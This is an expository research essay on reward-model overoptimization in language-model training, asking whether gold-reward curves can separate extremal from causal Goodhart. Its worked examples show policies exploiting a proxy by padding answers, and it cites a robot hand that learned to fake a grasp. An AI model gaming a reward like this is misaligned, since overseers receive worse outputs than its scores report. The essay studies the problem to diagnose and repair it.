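# Can reward-model curves distinguish extremal from causal Goodhart?

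## Reward models, overoptimization curves and the two explanations

A reward model is a language model modified to give a single number for a whole response instead of predicting the next word. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better. They then adjust a second language model, the policy, so that its responses score highly. They use the reward model's scores because they cannot ask people to judge every response.

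A reward model's score is only a proxy for quality, and it becomes less reliable as responses are optimized against it. A little optimization improves the responses, but with more, the score keeps rising while quality levels off and often drops. Researchers call optimization past the point of peak quality "overoptimization" and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

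There are two explanations for the drop in quality. On the extremal explanation, optimization moves the policy toward responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the learned relation between text and quality no longer holds. On the causal explanation, the reward model scores responses higher for a feature that accompanies good responses without making them good (length is the most commonly suspected), and the policy produces more of that feature without producing better responses. Keeping the policy near familiar responses should prevent most of the damage if the extremal explanation is right. If the causal one is right, a policy can go wrong even among familiar responses, and the remedy is training data that includes long bad responses and short good ones. The best-known evidence is a curve of quality against the amount of optimization, and it is not obvious that any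 such curve could favour one explanation over the other.

### How a reward model learns

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the basic recipe. A labeller reads a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picks the better summary. The reward model reads the post x and a summary y and outputs a score r(x, y). Training then lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

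The difference between two summaries' scores therefore represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%. The loss depends only on differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the recipe to general requests to produce InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. To test how well the reward models generalized to new labellers, the team split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the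 labellers they were trained on. So even before any optimization, such a reward model gets about three pairs in ten wrong. Some of that error is unavoidable, because the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Both explanations for the drop start from this training procedure. The data cover a limited range of responses, and the loss does not depend on scores outside that range. The loss also falls whenever the scores rank a pair correctly, whatever property of the text they are based on. A score that tracks accuracy can therefore have the same loss as one that tracks a feature that usually accompanies accuracy.

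### Two ways to optimize, and a measure of distance

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler method and does not change the policy. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty, β log[π(y|x)/π_init(y|x)], from the score, where π is the current policy, π_init is the initial one and β sets the penalty's strength. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason is a precaution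 against extremal Goodhart.

The policy that maximizes the penalized score has a closed form, known as exponential tilting, which multiplies each response's probability under the initial policy by exp(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Researchers can approximate this policy without any training by reweighting a large pool of sampled responses.

To compare mild optimization with severe, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

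KL(π ‖ π_init) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y|x)/π_init(y|x)].

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0. If every response the optimized policy produces is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as it was under the initial policy, the divergence is 2 nats. KL behaves like a squared distance, so most plots use its square root, d = √KL, as the horizontal axis.

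For best-of-n the usual formula needs no measurement at all:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 19, this gives 2.94 − 0.95, or about 2 nats, and a distance d of about 1.4. With n = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, and with n = 60,000 it gives 10. Except at small n, each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, which is why best-of-n experiments stop at modest distances.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, and it can be a loose one. In their toy example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most double the probability of the higher-scoring output, however large n becomes, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The error is small when every response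 is improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.001 nats for n = 19 and δ of one in a million. The formula is probably safe to use for responses of a paragraph or more, but it is unsafe for one-word answers.

### The gold model

Stiennon and colleagues measured the rise and fall with human labellers. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked the labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The team also saw overoptimization with ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts overlapping words, so a proxy need not be a neural network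 to fail in this way.

A careful version of that experiment is too expensive to run with people, because the effects are small, preferences vary, and a smooth curve needs many points, each with many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had built, and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model compared pairs of responses from the policy and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. It labelled 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of them for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized policies against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and measured the gold reward at every distance from the initial policy. They rescaled the scores so that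 the initial policy averages 0 and the gold reward has a variance of 1.

The resulting gold curve rises and then falls, as it did with human judges. This set-up makes the curve easy to produce, with almost no measurement noise. But as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, and leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. That second gap exists because labellers can choose a response that only looks right. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it was not.

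That omission matters more for the causal explanation than for the extremal one. Suppose human labellers overrate confident prose, and the gold model learned to do the same from their labels. Confident prose then counts as quality in the synthetic set-up, so a proxy that rewards it is correct. A spurious feature is one that the reward model rewards even though changing it alone does not improve the response. The set-up can reveal such a feature only if the gold model does not reward it too.

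Researchers still use the design, at a larger scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They optimize with best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and with exponential tilting. In one variant they draw the labels at random according to the gold model's log odds, which changes a third of them. This imitates the inconsistency of human labellers, though not their shared biases. The rise and fall does not seem to require a separate reward model, since the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines under direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without one.

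### Regressional, extremal, causal

Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) described them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and who allows only states of the world where M exceeds a threshold. For a language model, the states are responses, G is the gold reward and M is the proxy reward.

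Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant. The metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for favourable noise. The pupil with the top mark in a class test is probably able and was probably also lucky, so they will tend to score lower on a second test, though still above average. Gao and colleagues calculate the size of the effect when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. The expected gold reward then rises at Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)) times the rate of the proxy reward. If the variances are equal, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average 2 points better than average. Under these assumptions, regressional Goodhart can slow the rise of the gold curve but cannot make it fall, so the drop needs another explanation, or noise that does not meet the assumptions.

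Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

One is an oversimplified relation, which they call model insufficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer of L words has quality 10L − 0.01L² at every length, and that all the training answers are shorter than 100 words. In that range the squared term hardly matters, and the straight line 10L fits well. The training answers cover too little of the range to show that quality peaks at 500 words and is back at zero by 1,000, where the straight line predicts 10,000.

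The other is a real change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. The reading tracks expected storm damage up to that limit, and a different relation applies above it. More observations of moderate winds would not help, whereas a better fit to the same range might, in principle, help with the oversimplified relation.

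Causal Goodhart requires somebody to act on the system in a way that itself breaks the relation between the metric and the goal. For example, a teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the metric without teaching the students anything. Manheim and Garrabrant draw three diagrams that differ in where the regulator intervenes.

In the shared-cause diagram, a factor X produces both the metric and the goal, and the regulator acts on X. For example, two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills every pupil in test-taking, scores on both tests may well go up, but the skill no longer distinguishes one pupil from another, so the correlation between the tests is likely to weaken. The metric then becomes a poorer guide to any further step the teacher takes, even if the pupils are no worse off.

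In the intermediary diagram, the goal influences X, X influences the metric, and the regulator sets X. For example, an infection raises body temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. A pill that lowers the fever also lowers the reading, without treating the infection. The altered grades are an example of the remaining diagram, direct manipulation of the metric, in which the prior relationship between metric and goal doesn't matter.

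Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own goals causes the collapse. It does not contribute to the curves of Gao and colleagues, who judged their models too weak for it.

These definitions become harder to tell apart when applied to reward models. Gao and colleagues illustrate both the extremal and the causal variant with answer length. In their extremal example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, but the relationship fails beyond some length. In their causal example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the proxy again learns to reward length, and optimization produces longer answers that are no better. The correlation in the causal example comes from a shared cause, but the example does not match Manheim and Garrabrant's shared-cause diagram. Acting on the shared cause would mean making answers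 more informative, which would be desirable. Padding an answer is closer to tampering with the metric. It is disputed whether best-of-n acts on anything at all, since it only picks among answers the policy has already written.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. They expect causal Goodhart to behave like regressional Goodhart, leaving gold reward below proxy reward without itself causing gold reward to fall. This is an interpretation of their curves, as they ran no experiment that would distinguish a proxy with an extremal fault from one with a causal fault.

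### Where a difference might show

The shape of the gold curve is the obvious way to try to tell the two explanations apart. Gao and colleagues' reading implies that causal Goodhart would produce an early and steady shortfall, while extremal Goodhart would produce a later downturn.

The effect of the reward model's size and training data could also help distinguish the two explanations. A larger model, or one trained on more comparisons, should better fit a relation that was oversimplified. It is less clear that it would stop relying on a spurious feature, because more data of the same kind contain the same correlation.

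Researchers can also edit a single feature and leave the rest of the response alone. For example, they can pad an answer that is well within the range of the training data. If the proxy reward goes up but the gold reward does not, distance from the training data is a poor explanation for the error.

Finally, they can keep the reward model and change the policy. Which responses count as extreme depends on where a policy starts and how it changes, so an extremal failure might appear with one policy and not another. But if the reward model wrongly favors longer answers, that error should appear with any policy that can write them.

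## Whether choosing among samples can produce a causal failure

Gao and colleagues took their categories from Manheim and Garrabrant, but the two papers define causal Goodhart differently, which affects how to interpret a gold curve. Manheim and Garrabrant require an intervention and warn that extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones, so a causal failure could make the gold curve fall. Gao and colleagues expect no fall because they regard causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. A falling curve is therefore evidence against the causal explanation only under Gao and colleagues' account.

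### Picking long answers and padding short ones

Gao and colleagues turn their account of regressional Goodhart into one of causal Goodhart by replacing the noise in the proxy reward with a feature that is correlated with quality, although "selecting on the feature does not increase the gold score". That is true when an answer is padded to add the feature, but usually false when an answer is picked because it already has the feature. As an invented example, suppose that an answer's length and its quality each equal its informativeness plus independent noise, and that informativeness and both noise terms are normally distributed with a variance of 1. (Manheim and Garrabrant use a model of this kind for a shared cause that the regulator has overlooked.) An answer 4 units longer than average is then, on average, 2 units more informative and 2 units better. A reward model given only length would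 learn to award half a point per unit, and its predictions for the long answers that best-of-n picks would be correct on average. Padding an average answer by 4 units would also raise its predicted quality by 2, but its actual quality would not change.

A reward model can rely entirely on a feature that has no effect, and choosing among samples will not expose the fault as long as the samples resemble the training data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the samples do resemble it at first, because the training pairs were responses from the policy to the same prompt. Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that a causal mistake combined with selection alone produces either a worse case of regressional Goodhart or an extremal failure, but never causal Goodhart.

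Whether the failure is regressional or extremal depends on what else affects the feature. Length, for example, depends on wordiness as well as informativeness. If wordiness varies in the same way as the error that the reward model already allows for, it adds more noise and the failure is regressional. If it is distributed differently, the failure is extremal. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a loop that repeats a sentence up to the word limit. Best-of-4 will almost never include one. Best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance of including one, and a reward model that rewards length will pick it. Gold reward can rise and then fall in this way without anyone intervening.

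Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar result when selection leaves only candidates with the same value of the shared cause. If a prompt asks for a single date, all the correct answers are about equally informative, so the longest of a thousand has more words without being much more informative.

In the simple model above, padding leaves quality unchanged. An intervention that increases a feature can do harm only if it also makes something else that matters worse. The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* gives a causal model where this happens, based on the old story of Soviet nail factories that planners judged by the number of nails. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Extra machines raise only the number, so the number is a fine guide to how many machines to buy. Smaller moulds raise the number but make each nail smaller. In a factory that makes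 too few nails, shrinking the moulds raises the value of the output at first and then lowers it.

A reader's comment under the post gives a geometric version of the story. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the factory can only reach points where x² + y² = 2. As x increases from 0 to 1, the goal rises from 1.41 to 2, then falls back to 1.41 as x reaches 1.41.

The nail factory shows that a causal structure can produce a rise and fall, contrary to what Gao and colleagues expect. It is not quite a counterexample, though, because the number of nails does contribute to their value. The proxy is incomplete, whereas a reward model that favors padding rewards something that adds no value.

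### Two readings of the length example

Gao and colleagues' two length examples can describe the same reward model. In the causal example, length only correlates with informativeness. The extremal example does not specify why longer answers are better within the training range. Length might itself help the reader, or it might only correlate with informativeness there too.

In *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, a post based on ideas by Justin Shovelain, Mateusz treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about a causal diagram, in which arrows run from an intervention to a target and from the target to a measurement. He classifies causal Goodhart as a structural error, which is a mistake about which arrows exist. Extremal Goodhart is a special case of a functional error, which is a mistake about the formula that goes with an arrow.

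Answer length illustrates the difference. If lengthening an answer never improves it, the reward model has in effect added a causal arrow that does not exist. If lengthening helps up to 500 words and hurts after that, the arrow is real but the reward model has the wrong curve for it. The training data can look the same in both cases, but lengthening one ordinary answer would give different results.

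The typology is less helpful for deciding which name applies. Mateusz describes regressional Goodhart as a case where an intervention affects the measurement directly as well as through the target. Padding an answer also affects the proxy reward directly, so it could count as regressional or causal. And because he describes every failure as the result of an intervention, his scheme has no separate category for selection.

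Some authors do not separate the extremal and causal explanations. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the proxy breaks down on out-of-distribution responses, and superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. This may well describe many real failures, but it combines an extremal claim about where the reward model fails with a causal claim about what it rewards, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

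### Is reinforcement learning selection or intervention?

On the strict definition, best-of-n cannot produce causal Goodhart for any n, because it only picks among the initial policy's responses. It can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the initial policy. If the initial policy produces a response once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 will return it at most once in a thousand.

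Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. It is arguably selection, because each update only reweights responses that the policy has already written, and nobody edits a response to make it longer. Gao and colleagues mention the view that this kind of training is a form of Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior. Bayesian inference only reweights possibilities that already have some probability. Exponential tilting, the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, is also a reweighting.

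Best-of-n and exponential tilting are both selection in the sense that, for a given prompt, they change each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its proxy reward. They shift probability toward responses with higher proxy rewards, but the average gold reward at each level of proxy reward stays the same as under the initial policy. If a trained policy's responses have a lower average gold reward than the initial policy's responses with the same prompt and proxy reward, training has changed how the policy writes in a way that selection cannot.

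Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this property, and the argument for intervention starts there. Each update starts from the policy the previous one produced, so later updates reweight responses that the initial policy would almost never have produced. Suppose training raises the probability of every word in a 100-word response from 0.3 to 0.6. The whole response becomes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely, and nobody could have found it by sampling from the initial policy. The updates also change parameters that all responses share, so rewarding a few padded answers can produce a general habit of padding, even on prompts that the policy used to answer briefly. Under the initial policy, long answers were mostly long because they contained more information, but length no longer indicates this once the policy pads everything.

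The argument for selection is convincing when training lasts a few updates, but much less so when it lasts thousands. *Selection vs Control*, a post by Abram Demski, proposes dividing optimization into two clusters, selection and control, but gives examples instead of a formal definition. Manheim replies in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* that the two form something of a continuum. Reinforcement learning on a language model seems to move along that continuum from selection toward control as training continues.

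The choice of learning algorithm may also matter. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) gives a simple example in which an agent can mistake a correlate of its objective for a cause. An off-policy method, which can learn from behaviour other than its current policy's, made this mistake, while an on-policy method, which learns from what its current policy does, did not. PPO is on-policy, but that offers little protection here. PPO can correctly learn that padding raises the proxy reward, but the mistake is in the reward model, which developers fitted to earlier comparisons.

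### What "cause" means when the text fixes the score

Manheim restated the strict view in a 2018 blog post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. He writes that if someone has the causal structure wrong and optimizes anyway, the result can be regressional or extremal Goodhart but "is not causal Goodhart", and the usual precautions against overoptimization still apply. Causal Goodhart occurs when the action changes the causal structure. His example is a campaign to kill birds that eat crops, which overlooks that the birds also eat other pests.

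This version of the strict view is not easy to apply. A commenter asked Manheim whether he meant that the action takes a causal model outside its domain of validity. He partly agreed, although that sounds a lot like extremal Goodhart. Mateusz objects that, strictly speaking, no intervention on a diagram's variables can change the diagram. If one seems to, the diagram left something out, such as the fact that the birds were eating pests all along.

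In the synthetic set-up, reinforcement learning can change the responses but not how they are scored, because the gold model is fixed. That model computes its score from the prompt and the response alone. Informativeness is therefore another feature of the text, not a hidden influence behind it like the infection behind a fever.

Length causes gold reward in this setting if changing the length, with the other features held fixed, changes the gold reward. The whole text determines both rewards whether the reward model is good or bad, so a causal diagram is informative only if it divides the text into features, and that division is partly a matter of choice. No edit changes only length, since repeating a sentence adds repetition and adding an example adds content. Anyone who claims that length is spurious therefore has to specify the kind of lengthening. They should also specify the starting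 point, because an extra sentence might improve a 20-word answer and spoil a 600-word one.

With human labels, the text alone no longer determines which answer is preferred. Two labellers can choose differently between the same two answers because one of them knows the subject. Suppose a company sends its medical prompts to doctors, who like thorough answers, and the rest to hurried generalists, who like short ones. The reward model may learn that medical answers should be long, when the preference comes from who did the labelling. The company could discover this by having the generalists label some medical prompts, but not by editing the answers.

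Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, allow for causes of this kind. Their formalism includes a true goal, a proxy metric, the variables that a model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables. They distinguish three causal structures: ordinary confounding, where a third factor influences both correlated variables; a new structure that they call "mirror confounding"; and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. They conclude that learning from such a structure without being aware of it drives the proxy away from the goal. They attribute the failure to what the model has learned, which is closer to Gao and colleagues' view than to the strict one. Their hidden variables fit human labels better than the synthetic set-up, where the proxy and gold models receive the same text.

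### Two working definitions

On the strict definition, causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes a feature, or the score itself, in a way that breaks its usual relation to quality. Best-of-n cannot produce this failure because it only chooses among existing samples, but reinforcement learning can, to the extent that it changes how the policy writes.

Under the broad definition, causal Goodhart occurs when any method of optimization exploits a reward model that credits a spurious feature. The fault is in the reward model, so researchers can test for it by editing responses, without first deciding whether PPO intervenes. This fault may do no damage under mild selection, as with the long answers in the first example. The broad definition also overlaps with extremal Goodhart, since a repetition loop that scores highest because of its length is a case of both. From here on, "causal Goodhart"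 has the broad meaning unless the text specifies the strict one.

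## Why the same curve can come from either cause

On the broad definition, causal Goodhart is a fault in what the reward model credits. A gold curve shows only how average quality changes as optimization increases. Under best-of-n and exponential tilting, that average depends on very few facts about the responses, so a reward model with an extremal fault and one with a causal fault can have exactly the same gold curve.

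### What the curve depends on

For a single prompt, let u be a response's percentile, meaning the share of the initial policy's responses with a lower proxy reward. Best-of-n selects a sampled response if the other n − 1 samples all score below it, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n samples could be the one selected, so best-of-n multiplies the response's original probability by about n·u^(n−1). With n = 10, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely as before, and the median response becomes about one fiftieth as likely.

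Beirami and colleagues give the exact formula, which also holds when some responses are common enough to be sampled more than once. The new probability of a response is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the share of the initial policy's responses that score no higher than that response, and F⁻ is the share that score lower.

Under best-of-n and exponential tilting alike, a response's initial probability changes by a factor k(r) that depends only on its proxy reward r. The average gold reward after selection is then

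E[k(r) · gold] = E[k(r) · E(gold | r)],

where all the averages are over the initial policy's responses. The right-hand side replaces each response's gold reward with the average for responses that have the same proxy reward. This makes no difference to the total, because those responses all get the same factor. The horizontal axis is KL = E[k(r) · log k(r)], which does not involve gold reward at all.

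So the gold curve for a prompt depends on only two things: how proxy rewards are spread under the initial policy, and the average gold reward at each level of proxy reward. For best-of-n the first of these drops out if percentiles replace scores, because percentiles are always spread evenly between 0 and 1. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this form. If g(u) is the average gold reward at percentile u, best-of-n achieves

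∫₀¹ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Neither paper is about the dispute between the extremal and causal explanations, but their results imply that two causal structures must produce the same gold curve, at every n and every β, if they agree on the distribution of proxy rewards and on the average gold reward at each proxy reward level. If the structures agree in these ways on each prompt, they also produce the same curve averaged over prompts, which is what researchers usually plot.

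The argument does not cover PPO, which can change the average gold reward at a given proxy reward.

### A whole curve from one pool of answers

Researchers use this property to save computation. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions using a web browser, explains how to estimate quality for many values of n from one pool of samples. The team draws N answers to a question, sorts them from worst to best by proxy reward, and scores each with a second reward model trained on separate data. The estimate for best-of-n is the sum of the second model's scores, each weighted by the share of n-answer subsets in which that answer has the highest proxy reward. For the answer in position i, this share is C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Gao and colleagues used the same estimator for their best-of-n curves.

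A pool of four answers is enough to make gold reward rise and then fall. Suppose their gold rewards, in order of proxy reward from worst to best, are 1, 3, 4 and 2. Best-of-1 averages 2.5. Best-of-2 picks the answers with probabilities 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which averages 2.83. Best-of-3 averages 2.5 again, and best-of-4 always picks the last answer and gets 2. The calculation uses only the answers' proxy and gold rewards, so the curve would be the same whether the last answer is bad because it is longer than anything in the training data or because it is an ordinary answer full of padding.

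Khalaf and colleagues similarly produced a rise and fall on a larger scale. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and scored them with a proxy reward model. They then set the gold reward equal to the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the proxy reward rose. Under best-of-n, gold reward rose and then fell. Their rule for assigning gold rewards doesn't refer to any feature of a response, so one could afterwards explain the curve as either extremal or causal Goodhart.

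HedgeTune, the same team's algorithm for choosing n, needs only pairs of proxy and gold rewards. A developer can therefore use it to decide when to stop sampling without knowing why quality falls, but would need to know the cause to repair the reward model.

Causal inference has a general result of this kind. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: which things occur together, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, according to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026). *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine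 the effects of interventions. Every point on a best-of-n curve is a weighted average over unedited answers, so the curve gives only first-level information.

### Two cases with one curve

An invented example shows how different the underlying causes can be. Suppose the lengths of the initial policy's answers to a prompt are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50 words. Let x be an answer's length in standard deviations above the mean, so a 350-word answer has x = 3. The proxy reward is x.

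In the length case, which is extremal, gold reward depends on length alone:

gold = x − 0.25x².

Adding words improves an answer up to 300 words and makes it worse after that, regardless of what the words are. The reward model has learned an oversimplified relation that works for most of the answers it was likely to be trained on.

In the padding case, which is causal, an answer's length is made up of information i and padding w, both in units of 50 words and both relative to a typical 200-word answer:

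x = i + w, gold = i − w.

Information always helps and padding always hurts. Among the initial policy's answers of length x, padding averages 0.125x². A 250-word answer thus has about 44 more words of information than a 200-word answer and 6 more words of padding, while a 400-word answer has 100 more of each. This could happen because the policy runs out of things to say. (The formula also gives very short answers extra padding, which is unrealistic, but selection for length soon leaves those answers behind.)

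Since padding averages 0.125x², information averages x − 0.125x². Subtracting one from the other gives

E[gold | x] = x − 0.25x²,

exactly as in the length case.

A reward model that is linear in length learns the same line in either case. Its slope is 1, because the squared term is symmetric around the average length and so doesn't change the slope. In the length case, the line accounts for 89% of the variance in gold reward, so developers would have little reason to distrust it. Training on comparisons might give a somewhat different slope, but that would not affect the gold curve. As Gao and colleagues point out, rescaling the proxy leaves best-of-n unchanged, and under exponential tilting it only changes which β corresponds to which distance.

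Exponential tilting shifts the average of x from 0 to some value m and leaves its standard deviation at 1. The KL divergence is m²/2, so m = 1.414d. The average of x² rises from 1 to m² + 1. The gain in average gold reward is therefore

m − 0.25m² = 1.414d − 0.5d².

| Average length | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in information (padding case) | Gain in padding (padding case) | Gain in gold reward (both cases) |
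|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 words | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 300 words | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 350 words | 4.5 | 3 | 1.875 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| 400 words | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Gold reward peaks at 2 nats and returns to its starting value at 8 nats, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The equation has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n results. Best-of-n gives a slightly different curve, which is also identical in the two cases. The gain in gold reward is about 0.56 at n = 2, 1.11 at n = 10, 1.19 at n = 30 and 0.83 at n = 1,000. The best-of-n curve has a higher peak because the answers best-of-n picks vary less in length than tilted ones.

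The correlation between proxy and gold reward does not distinguish the two causes either. Under exponential tilting, the gold curve rises while the two rewards are positively correlated among the policy's current responses and falls once the correlation is negative, so reporting that the correlation has collapsed only restates the fall in the curve. In the example, the correlation reaches zero at an average of 300 words in both cases.

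Plotting gold reward against proxy reward for individual answers would not help either. If every answer of length x has exactly 0.125x² of padding, the two cases give every answer the same pair of scores. If padding varies among answers of the same length, gold reward is more scattered in the padding case, but adding random noise to gold reward in the length case would produce the same scatter.

Reading the selected answers doesn't help identify the cause either. The formula for the length case does not specify what long answers contain, so they could have the same mixture of information and padding as in the other case. A researcher would then see long, padded, poor answers in both cases and might well blame the padding. But in the length case, cutting 50 words of information from a 400-word answer would improve it just as much as cutting 50 words of padding.

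### Changing one answer by 50 words

Editing single answers can separate the two cases, but only if the edits are well chosen. Suppose a researcher adds 50 words, either all padding or all information, to an answer of 200 words (x = 0) or 350 words (x = 3). The proxy reward rises by 1 in every case. Gold reward changes as follows.

| Edit | Length case (extremal) | Padding case (causal) |
|---|---|---|
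| Add padding to a 200-word answer | +0.75 | −1 |
| Add information to a 200-word answer | +0.75 | +1 |
| Add padding to a 350-word answer | −0.75 | −1 |
| Add information to a 350-word answer | −0.75 | +1 |

The differences between 0.75 and 1 depend on the invented numbers, so only the signs matter, and the signs differ in two rows. If padding makes an answer of ordinary length worse, length itself did not make longer answers better. If new information improves an answer that is already very long, length itself does not make very long answers worse.

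The other two edits come out the same way in both cases, and the best-known complaint about optimized policies concerns one of them. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments, their optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. A very long padded answer is bad in the length case too, although people often cite such answers as evidence that the reward model has a spurious preference for length.

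The two cases also need different repairs. Suppose developers collect many more long answers from the initial policy, and the reward model learns the curve x − 0.25x² perfectly. This would fix the length case. In the padding case, padding a 200-word answer to 250 words would still raise the proxy reward by 0.75 while lowering gold reward by 1. A policy that learned to pad its ordinary answers could exploit this, but the gold curve would not reveal it, because best-of-n selection from the initial policy would stop choosing overlong answers.

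A defender of the extremal explanation might object that the padded 250-word answer is unusual despite its ordinary length, because it has 50 words of padding where an answer of that length typically has 6. The strength of this objection depends on how much padding varies among answers of the same length. If the standard deviation is 25 words, about one 250-word answer in 25 has at least that much padding, so the edited answer is uncommon but not extreme. If padding barely varies, the edited answer is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the model's error is partly a failure of extrapolation. A careful experimenter would therefore check that edited answers are ordinary in their padding as well as their length.

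When padding varies, a researcher can also get evidence about the cause without editing, by comparing answers that have the same length but different amounts of padding. In the length case, these answers are equally good on average. In the padding case, each unit of padding that replaces information lowers gold reward by 2. This comparison needs a measure of padding, which a gold curve does not include. It also assumes that answers with more padding are no worse in other ways, which seems doubtful because a policy may well pad most on questions it cannot answer correctly. Editing avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the same answer.

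### What a falling curve does rule out

A fall in gold reward is still informative, because the simplest causal model cannot produce one. In the earlier shared-cause example, where informativeness produces both length and quality, quality rises on average by half a unit for each unit of length, however long the answer. Under exponential tilting, the gold curve is the straight line

gain = d.

At a distance of 2.83, gold reward has returned to its starting point in the padding case but is still rising in this model. A clear fall in a measured curve would refute the model.

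Gao and colleagues are therefore right to expect that causal Goodhart causes no fall when a shared cause has linear effects and the distributions are normal. But this doesn't hold for every reward model that credits a spurious feature.

A harmful feature does not by itself make gold reward rise and then fall, either. Suppose gold reward is i − w as before, but information and padding are independent and normally distributed. If information accounts for three quarters of the variance in length and padding for one quarter, average gold reward rises by 0.5 for each unit of length. If the proportions are reversed, it falls by 0.5 per unit from the start. The gold curve is a straight line in both versions. A rise and fall requires a nonlinear relation between length and average gold reward, which in the padding case comes from the growing share of padding. Almost all of the extra length is information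 near 200 words, but only half is near 300 words and none is near 400.

The distribution of errors can also bend the curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error has a heavier tail than the goal, goal and proxy can be negatively correlated among the top proxy values, even without a spurious feature.

### Is growing padding a change of regime?

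Someone who favours the extremal explanation could accept all of this and still classify the padding case as extremal. They might argue that the relation between length and padding is different among long answers, so selection has moved into a region where the old relation fails, which is what "extremal" means. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably agree, since they write that if a metric has an additional cause that the regulator has ignored, and this cause "contains some nonlinearity, it is a regime change".

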